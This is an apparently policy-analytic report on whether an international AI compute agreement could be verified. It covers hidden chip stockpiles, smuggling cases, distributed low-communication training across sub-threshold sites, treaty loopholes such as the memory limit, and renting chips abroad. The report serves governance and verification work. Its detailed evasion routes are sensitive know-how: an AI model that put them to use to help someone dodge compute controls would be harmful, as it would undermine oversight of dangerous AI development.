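All these estimates of hidden chips are for the start of an agreement, when inspectors are weakest because they have to account for millions of chips that companies bought before anyone was keeping track. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that inspectors only have to solve this problem once if they can follow every new chip from then on. Besides TSMC and ASML, inspectors could also watch the only three companies that make the high-bandwidth memory AI chips need. A secret factory for frontier chips isn't feasible today because it would be too large and complex.

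The hidden site has to avoid discovery every year. If it has a 10% chance of exposure each year, the chance that it is found is 41% within five years and 65% within ten. If the yearly chance is only 2%, the ten-year figure is 18%. The yearly risk would probably change. It could rise as employees leave and investigators get better at their work, or fall as purchase records get older. A site that has survived several years is also likely to be unusually well hidden.

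The AI Futures Project relies on these extra years. One critic of *Plan A* worried that a long pause would use up America's lead and leave China's hidden program ahead. The group answered that this would happen only if inspectors couldn't find a program after it had finished diverting its chips. By 2040 in the scenario, the two countries are very confident that no covert program exists. They have better lie detectors and can check what AI chips are doing without exposing private information. The group thinks inspectors would very likely find a program with 500,000 H100e even without these inventions, but it is less sure of this.

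However, the inspectors' job also gets harder over time, because algorithmic progress lets smaller sites do more. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a site of about 1,100 H100e can do after two years what took 10,000 H100e at the start. Clymer's classifier found no site as small as 1,100 H100e. Inspectors would have to find much smaller sites within two years, unless the agreement also slowed research.

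### A small share of a very large total

A government could probably hide some AI chips, but only a small fraction of what the declared industry uses. In the *Plan A* scenario, AI research and development uses about half the compute, equivalent to 100 million H100 chips. The hidden program's 500,000 would be 1/200 of that, and even 2.8 million, the top of the group's range, would be about 1/36.

Hiding a million H100e in one place looks unrealistic, because the site would be as large as the biggest data centers now operating. A government would have to divide the chips, perhaps among 100 sites with 10,000 each. Each site would be harder to notice than a single complex, but there would be more sites to find and more people who knew the secret. If each site independently had a 1% chance of exposure in a given year, investigators would have a 63% chance of finding at least one that year. Training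 one very large model would also require coordinating work across the sites.

A small fraction of the world's compute can still be a lot of computing power. At its full rated speed, a program with 500,000 H100e would pass 10²⁷ FLOP in about 23 days, which would violate even the loosest of the proposed bans on training. With its small share of the world's chips, the program would likely fall behind an openly growing industry, but it might still be able to train a dangerous model.

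This assessment would prove too optimistic if a large AI data center were found that both satellites and business records had missed, or if a major company couldn't account for the chips it had bought. A small, easily hidden factory that could make frontier chips would be worse, because the hidden stock could then keep growing. Before signing anything, a government could test its detection methods by disguising a site of 10,000 H100e on its own territory and asking a separate team to find it. A few such trials would provide better evidence about deliberate concealment than Clymer's classifier can. Finding the owners of the 4.5 million untraced chips would also show whether the number truly unaccounted for is closer to a million or to a few thousand.

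## Training a large model across many small sites

A government that divided its hidden chips among many small sites would have to train one model across them over ordinary connections. Until a few years ago this was too slow to be practical, but researchers have since removed much of the delay.

### Why the chips usually sit together

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. They usually divide this work among groups of chips. Each group holds a complete copy of the model and processes a different share of the text. It then calculates a gradient, which has one number for every parameter and indicates how to change that parameter to reduce the model's errors. The groups average their gradients and all make the same change before starting the next step.

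At every step, each group must therefore send and receive about as much data as the model contains. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, put the speed of data-center links at hundreds of gigabytes a second within a server and tens between servers. The internet connections they consider carry hundreds of megabits a second, roughly a thousand times less than the links between servers.

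Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) includes an example with a connection of 60 megabits per second (Mbps), a typical home upload speed. Suppose the sites have ten minutes to exchange gradients at each step.

1. In 600 seconds, the connection carries 60 million × 600 = 36 billion bits.
2. Each site has to send its own gradient and receive the average, so half of this, 18 billion bits, is available for one gradient.
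3. At 32 bits per parameter, 18 billion bits cover about 560 million parameters, which Epoch AI rounds to 600 million.

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, over a thousand times as many. One exchange of its gradients would take about eight days at the same speed. Its training took roughly 235,000 steps, so the exchanges alone would take about 5,000 years.

### Letting each site work alone for a while

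The solution is to exchange less. Low-communication training means training one model at several sites that exchange updates rarely or in compressed form. Its best-known method is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which Google researchers introduced in 2023. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, describe how it works:

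1. Every site starts with the same model and its own share of the text.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for a fixed number of steps, usually 30 in their experiments. A standard training algorithm, the inner optimizer, makes these changes.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The difference records everything its copy learned in that round.
4. The sites average their differences.
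5. A second algorithm, the outer optimizer, uses the average to update the shared model. It has momentum, meaning that it carries over part of the direction of earlier rounds.
6. Every site receives the new shared model and starts another round.

Each round starts with a shared model θ, and each of the M sites trains its own copy for some local steps. If θₘ is the copy at site m after those steps, the averaged update is Δ = (1/M) Σ(θ − θₘ). The outer optimizer then calculates the next shared model from θ and Δ.

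*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives an example of the saving, in which a step takes 4 seconds and an exchange takes 60. The sites' chips work only 6.25% of the time if the sites exchange after every step, but more than 97% of the time if they exchange every 500 steps, or about every 33 minutes.

Compression shrinks each exchange further. A site can round its numbers to fewer bits or send only the largest changes, and in either case it can add what it left out to a later update. Sites can also keep training while they send data, so they spend less time waiting. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) combines this overlap with 4-bit numbers and has sites exchange different parts of the model at different times. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques together cut the necessary bandwidth about a hundredfold.

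### Google DeepMind's version

In the original DiLoCo, all the sites wait for the slowest one at the end of each round. Google DeepMind removed this wait in Decoupled DiLoCo, which it published in April 2026. Each site sends pieces of its model to a central program, which combines whatever arrives in time and returns the result. If a site fails, the others keep training, and the failed site can rejoin later.

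*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) compared this with ordinary training on models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, using eight groups of chips. The 9-billion-parameter model averaged 68.0% on text tests, against 67.8% with ordinary training, and 55.3% on image tests, against 56.2%. In a separate comparison, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports an overall average of 64.1%, against 64.4%. Quality dropped slightly when the team divided a 2-billion-parameter model's training among 16 groups.

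The bandwidth savings were much larger than these differences in quality. In a simulation of eight data centers training a 5-billion-parameter model, ordinary training needed 198 gigabits per second (Gbps) to keep the chips busy 95% of the time, while Decoupled DiLoCo with 4-bit compression needed 0.84 Gbps.

The team also trained a real 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 Gbps. This was about as fast as running the same method in one data center, and more than 20 times as fast as ordinary training over the same distance. Douillard and colleagues call the second comparison "somewhat contrived" because a company planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth.

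The result is only partial evidence that a covert program could train a large model across many small sites, because Google's sites were professional data centers, the models were small by current standards, and even 0.84 Gbps is 14 times the speed in Epoch AI's example.

### What dispersal wastes

The most obvious loss is time spent waiting for data, which developers have measured in real runs over the internet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a 72-billion-parameter model with up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. The participants trained separately for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so their chips were working 94.5% of the time. An earlier run, INTELLECT-1, reached about 82% with a much smaller model. Covenant's figure was higher largely because its updates were compressed to less than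 1/146 of their full size.

A second loss occurs because copies that train separately drift apart, and their average is less useful than an update from copies that stayed together. Charles and colleagues measured this loss with up to eight sites. With eight, a 35-million-parameter model had 3.9% more error on unseen text than one trained in the ordinary way, but a 2.4-billion-parameter model had only 1.1% more. With two sites, the larger model did slightly better than ordinary training.

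Drift therefore matters less for large models, but even a small percentage can take a lot of compute to make up. Epoch AI calculates that going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run at 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a run at one. Nobody has tested DiLoCo at anything like 10,000 sites, so this is a rough extrapolation.

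Small sites also run out of memory. Under DiLoCo, each site has to hold the whole model and the data its optimizer needs. If the model doesn't fit, the developer can train a smaller one on more text, but beyond a certain point this uses compute inefficiently. Alternatively, several sites can share one copy of the model, each holding some of its layers. These sites must pass intermediate results to one another throughout training, so developers normally keep them close together.

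Avraham and colleagues tested the second option in 2026 by compressing the intermediate results about a hundredfold. Their system trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model in 40 days on 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer chips. It processed 63% as much text per unit of computing power as a cluster of H100s. That figure combines several losses, so it doesn't show how much of the shortfall was due to memory limits alone.

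Chips also sit idle when equipment fails or some sites are slower than others. Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, point out that the slowest link can delay a whole exchange and one broken link can abort it. They reduced the waiting by letting sites average their models only approximately, though this reduced stability somewhat, and tested the method on models of up to about a billion parameters. The system built by Avraham and colleagues kept its speed while machines joined 669 times and left 607 times.

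The cost of duplicated staff and equipment is the least certain. Every site needs power, cooling, security and someone to replace broken parts. The experiments measured how well the training worked, not what one organization would spend to run hundreds of secret sites. Most of the training runs over the internet also used machines that other people already maintained.

### Training after pretraining

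Developers usually follow pretraining with reinforcement learning. The model tries many problems, a program scores its answers, and training makes successful approaches more likely. Most of the computing goes into generating the answers, which separate sites can do without exchanging gradients. Kryś and colleagues write that during reinforcement learning a model may run a thousand times for each calculation that changes its parameters, compared with once in pretraining.

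The sites producing attempts send back only text and scores. They also need new versions of the model, but they can keep working with a version that is a few steps old while the next one downloads. A 32-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter would take about 85 minutes to download over a 100 Mbps connection.

The company Prime Intellect used this approach in 2025 to train a model of that size, INTELLECT-2, with more than 800 machines. According to Epoch AI, the machines producing attempts used four times as much compute as the ones updating the model. The run showed that the arrangement works technically, but Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed worse than the model it started from. This may have nothing to do with the machines being scattered.

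Inference is even easier to distribute, because a site with enough memory for the model can answer questions by itself and exchange only text with other sites. Kryś and colleagues note that a single Apple desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory can run DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. A hidden program that already had a good model could therefore run automated researchers at scattered sites with little loss. Slow links between sites mainly hinder pretraining a new model.

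### A simulation of illegal training

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, built a simulator at MIRI to estimate how far a well-funded cheater could get with very small sites. Each site has at most 16 H100e, the largest undeclared cluster that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows, and a 100 Mbps connection with a 0.1-second delay. Training lasts about two years.

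The time limit reflects the risk that a run started later, with better technology, will overtake a long one. If chips and methods improve quickly and spending grows quickly, a developer does better by waiting. Rahman estimates the longest sensible run as 1/(g₁ + g₂ + g₃), where the terms are the growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. At recent rates, the limit is 4.5 months. If a treaty slowed growth to 6%, 50% and 3% a year, the limit would be 740 days. The two-year run therefore assumes that the treaty has already slowed research a great deal.

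To calculate a network's efficiency, the simulator multiplies several factors:

- The penalty for synchronizing rarely leaves about 91% of the compute for a 250-billion-parameter model with 50 local steps.
- Compression leaves 99%, a figure based on Covenant-72B.
- Drift between copies leaves between 15% and 90%, and is the main loss in most of the runs.
- If sites share a copy of the model, compressing the data they pass to one another causes a further loss.

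A separate adjustment accounts for models that are too small for the compute used to train them. It converts each run's compute into the amount a single site would need to train an equally good model of the ideal size. The table lists some of the cheapest networks the simulator found.

| Training compute after dispersal losses | Comparison | Sites | Hardware cost | Efficiency before adjusting for model size | Equivalent compute at one site |
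|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Just above the ban in the draft treaty | 2 | $1.6 million | 80% | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | $6.3 million | 60% | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Threshold in the EU's AI Act | 34 | $30.7 million | 37% | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Llama 3.1-405B | 625 | $441 million | 15% | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Threshold in California's SB 53 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 39% | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

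Efficiency recovers in the last row because pairs of sites share each copy of the model and synchronize more often. Even so, going from 625 sites to 4,706 multiplies the hardware cost by almost nine but less than doubles the equivalent compute.

Rahman concludes that networks of small sites could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold and match current frontier models. The simulation supports the first claim much better than the second. Its largest network produces a model equivalent to one trained with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP at a single site, which is about what OpenAI used for GPT-4 and a third of the estimate for GPT-5. Rahman considers the adjustment for model size too harsh in moderate cases, because developers often choose smaller models that are cheaper to run. But the largest network is not a moderate case, since it trains its model on about 51 times the ideal amount of text.

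The results for large networks are also the least reliable. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then extrapolated them to up to 250 times more copies. The simulation also assumes that the cheater has plenty of new text and that all sites finish at the same time. But Rahman generally chose pessimistic values beyond the tested range, and Covenant-72B compressed its updates far more than the simulator originally assumed.

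The hardware cost depends heavily on connection speed. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes $12.9 million of hardware at 1 Gbps, $30.7 million at 100 Mbps and $2.8 billion at 10 Mbps. Governments probably can't exploit this, since slowing everyone's internet that much would be politically impossible.

### The loophole and the proposed repair

The cheater in the simulation would break the draft treaty's rule against networking small clusters, but inspectors would struggle to enforce that rule. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that each site could stay below the registration limit, and that an owner whose site was discovered could deny that it belonged to a network.

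The limit also counted only processing speed. Nvidia's older A100 chip is slower than the H100 but can have as much memory, so a site could hold 50 A100s and still stay below 16 H100e. Those 50 chips have 4,000 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, compared with 1,280 for 16 H100s, so they can train a much larger model without help from other sites.

MIRI has therefore changed its definition so that clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of such memory must also register. Rahman estimates that this would reduce the largest model an unregistered site could train alone from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. A cheater would need about five times as many sites to produce an equally good model, and the hardware for a 10²⁵ FLOP run would cost roughly 50% more. MIRI had said a month earlier that the cost would nearly double.

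The number of sites rises faster than the cost because each site would hold fewer chips. A site with 50 A100s would have to shrink to 16. Five sites of that size would hold 80 chips, only 60% more than the original 50.

The change would make larger violations more difficult, but it wouldn't fully close the loophole, contrary to MIRI's post. The cheapest violation in Rahman's table uses two sites with 16 H100s each. Each site has exactly 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so the new rule wouldn't cover it. The burden on honest users would be small, since an ordinary server with eight H100s has half the permitted memory.

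### Real runs are still small

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized training runs had used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest frontier runs. Covenant-72B, one of the largest models trained over the internet, took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, less than half the limit on training in the strictest draft treaty.

The gap has probably grown since, because companies have built much larger data centers. A site with 1.11 million H100e, such as Colossus 2, could perform about 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days if its chips ran at 40% of their rated speed. That is about 7,000 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B.

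Covenant-72B is close in quality to older models of its size. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 67.1%, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. It did worse than LLaMA-2-70B on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, scoring 80.6% against 84.3%. Lidin and colleagues caution that the two models were trained on different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the slow links.

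The small size of these runs is weak evidence about what a government could do. Covenant-72B was small mainly because its participants had few chips. Epoch AI thinks much larger runs over the internet are technically feasible, and that the harder problem for decentralized projects is collecting enough computing power. A government with hundreds of thousands of hidden chips wouldn't have that problem, though nobody has yet done a run like this at that scale.

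Covenant's participants were also larger than the sites in Rahman's simulation. Each had eight B200s, or about 18 H100e, and so would have had to register under the draft treaty.

### More places to be noticed

People who favor chip-based agreements can reply that dispersal doesn't create any chips, and that every extra site is another chance for someone to notice the program. Kryś and colleagues make the first point themselves. Low-communication training lets developers use chips in more places, but it also increases the number they need. Rahman finds that a 10²⁵ FLOP run over 100 Mbps connections costs about three times as much as one at a single site.

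This is a good reply to the fear that dispersal would let a covert program catch up with the frontier, but it does little to protect a low compute threshold. The 34 sites in the 10²⁵ FLOP run would have 544 chips in total. The world has over 20 million frontier chips, so inspectors could account for 99.99% of them and still miss 544. The 10²⁶ FLOP run would need about 75,000 chips, which are much harder to lose track of.

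The second point also depends on the size of the network. If each site independently has a 0.1% chance of exposure each year, the chance that investigators find at least one during a two-year run is under 7% with 34 sites, 71% with 625 and more than 99.9% with 4,706. MIRI expects a secret network to need tens of thousands of sites with visiting technicians, any of whom might talk. The simulator's smaller violations need at most a few dozen sites, which a handful of trusted people could look after.

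Discovering one site might not end the program, because newer methods allow training to continue without it. Rahman therefore recommends that inspectors visit all suspected sites at the same time. Monitoring internet traffic would help very little, since most of it is encrypted and a site might use less bandwidth than an ordinary American household has. Rahman expects whistleblower programs to work well against private networks but poorly against states, because state employees are harder to reach and protect from abroad.

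A state could also use larger sites. If it divided 500,000 H100e among 50 sites of 10,000, Epoch AI's rule of thumb implies that it would need about twice as much compute as a single site to get the same result. With 31,250 sites of 16, it would need seven or eight times as much, and each site could hold only a fairly small model. A government with that many chips would probably choose the larger sites and connect them with good cables, but satellites can usually find sites that large unless someone has disguised them.

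## Obtaining AI chips without legal imports

A government could set some chips aside before an agreement began. To add more, it would need smugglers, a chip factory of its own or a foreign company willing to rent out computing power. The best evidence of how well these methods work comes from China, where buyers have been trying to get restricted American chips since the United States limited exports in October 2022.

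### How many chips smugglers moved

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's. Smuggling rose from about 159,000 H100e in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025.

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. The first follows chips as they leave legal channels:

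1. Add up the cases that prosecutors and journalists have alleged in public. These come to about 282,000 H100e.
2. Reduce the total, because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China.
3. Divide by the share of all smuggling that investigators have probably detected.

The third step matters most. A simplified calculation, using the midpoint of Epoch AI's range for each of the two biggest cases and assuming that reports are 80% accurate, gives about 153,000 H100e of detected smuggling. The estimate of total smuggling then depends on the share that is detected.

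| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million H100e |
| 25% | 610,000 H100e |
| 60% | 255,000 H100e |
| 80% | 190,000 H100e |

Epoch AI's median estimate is that investigators detect about 25% of chip smuggling. Its main text gives a range of 10% to 80%, while a footnote gives 10% to 60%. Nobody has measured this rate, so Epoch AI drew on estimated detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It expects investigators to detect more chip smuggling than drug smuggling, because catching a regular smuggler also reveals earlier deliveries. Its full simulation of this method gives a median of 530,000 H100e.

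The second method multiplies the number of sellers inside China by the number of chips each one handles. The *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have restricted chips. Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 sellers for that year, most of them handling between 200 and 12,000 chips each. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The result is 700,000 H100e, with an even wider range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

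The two methods agree fairly well with each other and with a figure of 452,000 H100e that combines earlier estimates by the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the newsletter ChinaTalk. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Epoch AI took many of its assumptions about sellers from CNAS, and ChinaTalk also built on CNAS's work.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a higher figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China. At about one kilowatt per H100e, that would be 1.5 million H100e. The report was written in December 2026, so its figure may include another year of smuggling.

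### Supermicro and Megaspeed

Two cases make up almost 90% of the alleged total. The larger involves servers from Supermicro, an American manufacturer. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a former sales manager, an outside contractor and the company's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, with conspiring to divert $2.5 billion worth of servers containing Nvidia chips. Epoch AI converts this to about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e.

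Prosecutors allege that the group sold the servers to a company in Southeast Asia, which sent them on to China. According to Fortune (2026), the indictment describes a warehouse with thousands of fake servers meant to convince auditors that the real ones had stayed there.

The contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls. Liaw denies the charges, and the former sales manager has not appeared in court (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Supermicro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders didn't know about the scheme. Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*).

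It is less clear how many of these servers reached China. The indictment alleges that most of the servers the intermediary ordered went there, but it specifically identifies only $510 million worth, from April and May 2025. Epoch AI therefore assumes that $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion worth arrived.

The evidence against Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, is weaker. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia counted servers equivalent to only about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 would be about 111,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's estimate of how many went to China ranges from none to all of them.

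Megaspeed says its business is lawful and has hired an American law firm to count its chips. The US Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024. According to *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (The Express Tribune, 2026), in June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed and federal agents inspected it, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six related companies on its trade blacklist on November 23, 2026. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reports that American and Singaporean investigations continue.

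If the missing chips did go to China, their new owners may have been using them for well over a year before the blacklisting. An investigation this slow would give a covert program plenty of time to train a model. But exposing an intermediary can lead investigators to its past customers, which is a serious problem for a program that has to stay hidden for a decade.

### What smuggled chips cost

Epoch AI puts resale prices in China at roughly 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, but individual deals vary. One seller received $103 million for about 2,000 chips that would have cost $50 million from the manufacturer. Another received $230 million for 4,800 chips worth $180 million, a premium of 28%. By November 2026, the black-market price of a rack with Nvidia's newer B300 chips had risen to $2.8 million (Downing, 2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*).

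The Supermicro figures work out to about $17,700 per H100e before any premium. The table shows how much the usual premium would reduce what a fixed budget buys, and how much it would raise the cost of the 500,000 H100e that the hidden program has in the *Plan A* scenario.

| Price paid | H100e for $1 billion | Cost of 500,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's price | 56,000 | $8.9 billion |
| 1.5 times as much | 38,000 | $13.3 billion |
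| Twice as much | 28,000 | $17.7 billion |

These budgets cover only the servers. If servers were 60% of a program's total costs, doubling their price would raise the total by 60%, so the same money would support about 63% as many chips rather than half as many.

An extra $9 billion would stop most companies but not a major government that thought the program was vital. That premium reflects today's market, where dozens of sellers compete. If the United States and China both enforced an agreement, sellers would run greater risks and would probably charge more. A government would still have more trouble finding enough chips than paying for them.

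### Why a covert program would probably get fewer

Smugglers have moved about twice the maximum share of the world's chips that the AI Futures Project thinks China could hide under *Plan A*. This doesn't refute the estimate, because China's buyers have had three advantages that a good agreement would remove.

Selling these chips is legal inside China. Smugglers have to divert them from other countries' legal channels, but once the chips arrive, shops can advertise them to anybody. If China had promised to declare all its chips, inspectors could read the same advertisements, so a hidden program would have to buy through a few trusted brokers or send its own agents abroad.

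Legal sales also provide cover, because they mean that an Nvidia server in a Chinese data center is not suspicious in itself. China imported almost $18 billion worth of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the export rules, before the United States restricted it in April 2025. Since January 2026, American officials have considered licenses for more powerful chips such as the H200 case by case, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explains. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, however, any undeclared cluster larger than 16 H100e would be a violation.

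The third advantage is that nobody tracks each chip from the factory to its final user. Nvidia checks some large orders. One Chinese broker's $120 million purchase was big enough to require a visit from Nvidia's staff, yet Epoch AI counts those chips among the ones smugglers diverted. Under the continuous tracking that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, smugglers might still fool an occasional auditor with a fake server, but the real server would be missing from a register that inspectors kept checking.

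Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would track chip production. Only two include measures to detect illegal trade, and inspectors would need these measures if tracking failed.

The record may also understate what a state could do, because most known smugglers were private brokers. A government could use its intelligence service and customs officers to smuggle chips, or it could take chips from companies on its own territory. But the chips smuggled so far have gone to many separate buyers, and a government might have trouble collecting them for one secret project without the owners noticing.

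### Keeping the chips running

AI chips break down often enough to interrupt large training runs several times a day. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on training a model with 405 billion parameters, records 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78% of the interruptions, including the 59% caused by faults in the chips or their memory.

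If interruptions increase in proportion to the number of chips, a site with 10,000 H100s would have one about every five hours, and a site with 1,000 would have one every two days. Low-communication training lets the other sites continue when one site is interrupted, but somebody still has to fix the broken machine.

Meta's chips did useful training more than 90% of the time despite the interruptions. Meta had experienced engineers, automatic tools for finding faults and a normal customer relationship with Nvidia. A covert program might have good engineers too, but it couldn't return a broken chip under warranty or ask the manufacturer to investigate a strange fault.

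Meta's figures also give a rough idea of how quickly a hidden stock of chips might shrink, which MIRI's treaty team couldn't estimate. The figures imply about one chip or memory fault a year for every ten chips, but a restart clears some faults, so permanent losses should be smaller. If 5% of chips failed permanently each year and the program couldn't replace them, 77% would still work after five years. At 10% a year, 59% would. Better methods could easily make up for the losses in that time, so wear alone would not stop a program.

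Owners of smuggled chips can already get some repairs. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen, China, were repairing restricted Nvidia chips. Technicians can also take working parts from dead servers. But repair shops are easier to find than chips, and inspectors enforcing an agreement would be interested in their customer lists. Liang notes that companies on the American blacklist have a harder time getting spare parts from the United States. Legal data centers have less trouble, since US guidance from 2026 lets "bona fide operators" continue servicing their chips, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

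Software is a smaller problem for now. Nvidia lets anyone download its standard drivers, so a hidden program can get updates through an ordinary computer. An agreement could change this by requiring chips to have a license built into their firmware, the basic software that controls the hardware. Three of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include such a license, which inspectors wouldn't have to renew in person. A program with older chips could choose not to install the new firmware, but it would also miss any fixes included in the update.

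### Domestic factories and secret ones

China doesn't depend entirely on foreign chips. Huawei designs the best-known Chinese AI chips, and SMIC, the country's largest chip manufacturer, makes them. Huawei's engineers wrote in 2025 that its Ascend 910C performs 752 trillion operations a second, about three-quarters as many as Nvidia's H100. About three 910Cs match one Nvidia B200.

Output is the bigger limitation. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported three months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. That would equal about 460,000 H100e. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought in more than that in 2025.

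Export controls bar SMIC from buying ASML's most advanced lithography machines, so it uses older ones that need more steps to produce the same patterns. The extra steps raise costs and leave more chips defective. High-bandwidth memory is also scarce in China, since the three main suppliers are South Korean and American.

Domestic production matters less for a covert program than these totals suggest, because the locations of the main factories are well known. Inspectors would want to count the chips leaving them, including any the manufacturer reports as defective. If a government secretly took 5% of Huawei's planned output for 2026, it would gain about 23,000 H100e a year. That is enough to exceed a low compute threshold quickly, but it would add less than 5% a year to a hidden stock of 500,000 H100e.

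The alternative is to make chips in a factory that inspectors don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten judge this infeasible today and for the next few years because a plant for frontier chips is so large and complex. Besides ASML's machines, the builders would need advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, and no other company does this at a scale and quality comparable to TSMC's. Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production at any factory that inspectors can't track, and normally barring chipmaking equipment from leaving the monitored system.

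Their judgment is about frontier chips, and it weakens if an agreement has to prohibit smaller amounts of computing. A program that could do dangerous work with slower chips would need only a simpler factory. Koopmanschap and Barten still expect such a factory to be larger and easier to find than the small data centers it would supply. Tracking the manufacturing equipment as well as the chips would help with both old and new designs.

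### Renting chips in other countries

A developer can also use chips that stay abroad. Chinese companies have rented computing power in overseas data centers, which American rules generally allowed when Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026. The 660,000 figure doesn't include these rented chips.

The United States restricted the practice on November 19, 2026. Exporters now need a license if they know that advanced chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the main provisions:

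- The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of chip speed.
- Data centers that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing the chips among linked sites.
- Data centers that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a license if they want to continue.
- Most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a license, because officials fear diversion there. Buyers with American headquarters can qualify for an exemption.

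The limit of 12 million units is equivalent to about 760 high-end chips, based on the law firm Perkins Coie's estimate that 790 million of the same units in an earlier rule equaled about 50,000. At full rated speed, 760 H100s would take just over two weeks to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit on training in the strictest draft treaty. The American rule aims to prevent large-scale use, and smaller customers could still break a strict treaty if nobody checked what they were computing.

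Nvidia has added its own restrictions. Downing reports that Nvidia's cloud partners face a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers, and that Chinese companies are finding it harder both to rent chips abroad and to buy permitted ones.

Renting chips can save a developer time, but it makes hiding harder. The owner of the data center sees how many chips the customer uses and who pays, and can cut off access at any moment. Under an agreement, the data center would probably be declared too, so inspectors could ask what the customer was training. A covert program would have to deceive both the owner and the inspectors, or find a data center in a country outside the agreement. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only the draft by Scher and colleagues would restrict cloud access for countries that hadn't joined.

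Losing rented chips could still set back developers that rely on them. Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas Nvidia chips, according to unnamed sources in a November 2026 report by *The Business Times*. This forecast doesn't measure lost capability, and Chinese developers have an interest in how officials judge the controls. Moonshot could go on hiring openly and buying Huawei's chips, while a covert program that lost the same access would have fewer ways to replace it.

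## How far behind a hidden program would fall

A program with a tenth of an open developer's chips would not necessarily progress at a tenth of the speed. Better methods would partly make up for the missing chips, but researchers need chips to test their ideas, so the methods would also improve more slowly. The slowdown factor combines these effects by measuring how many times longer a developer takes to make the same gain in capability after losing some of its resources.

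### What happens when the chips disappear

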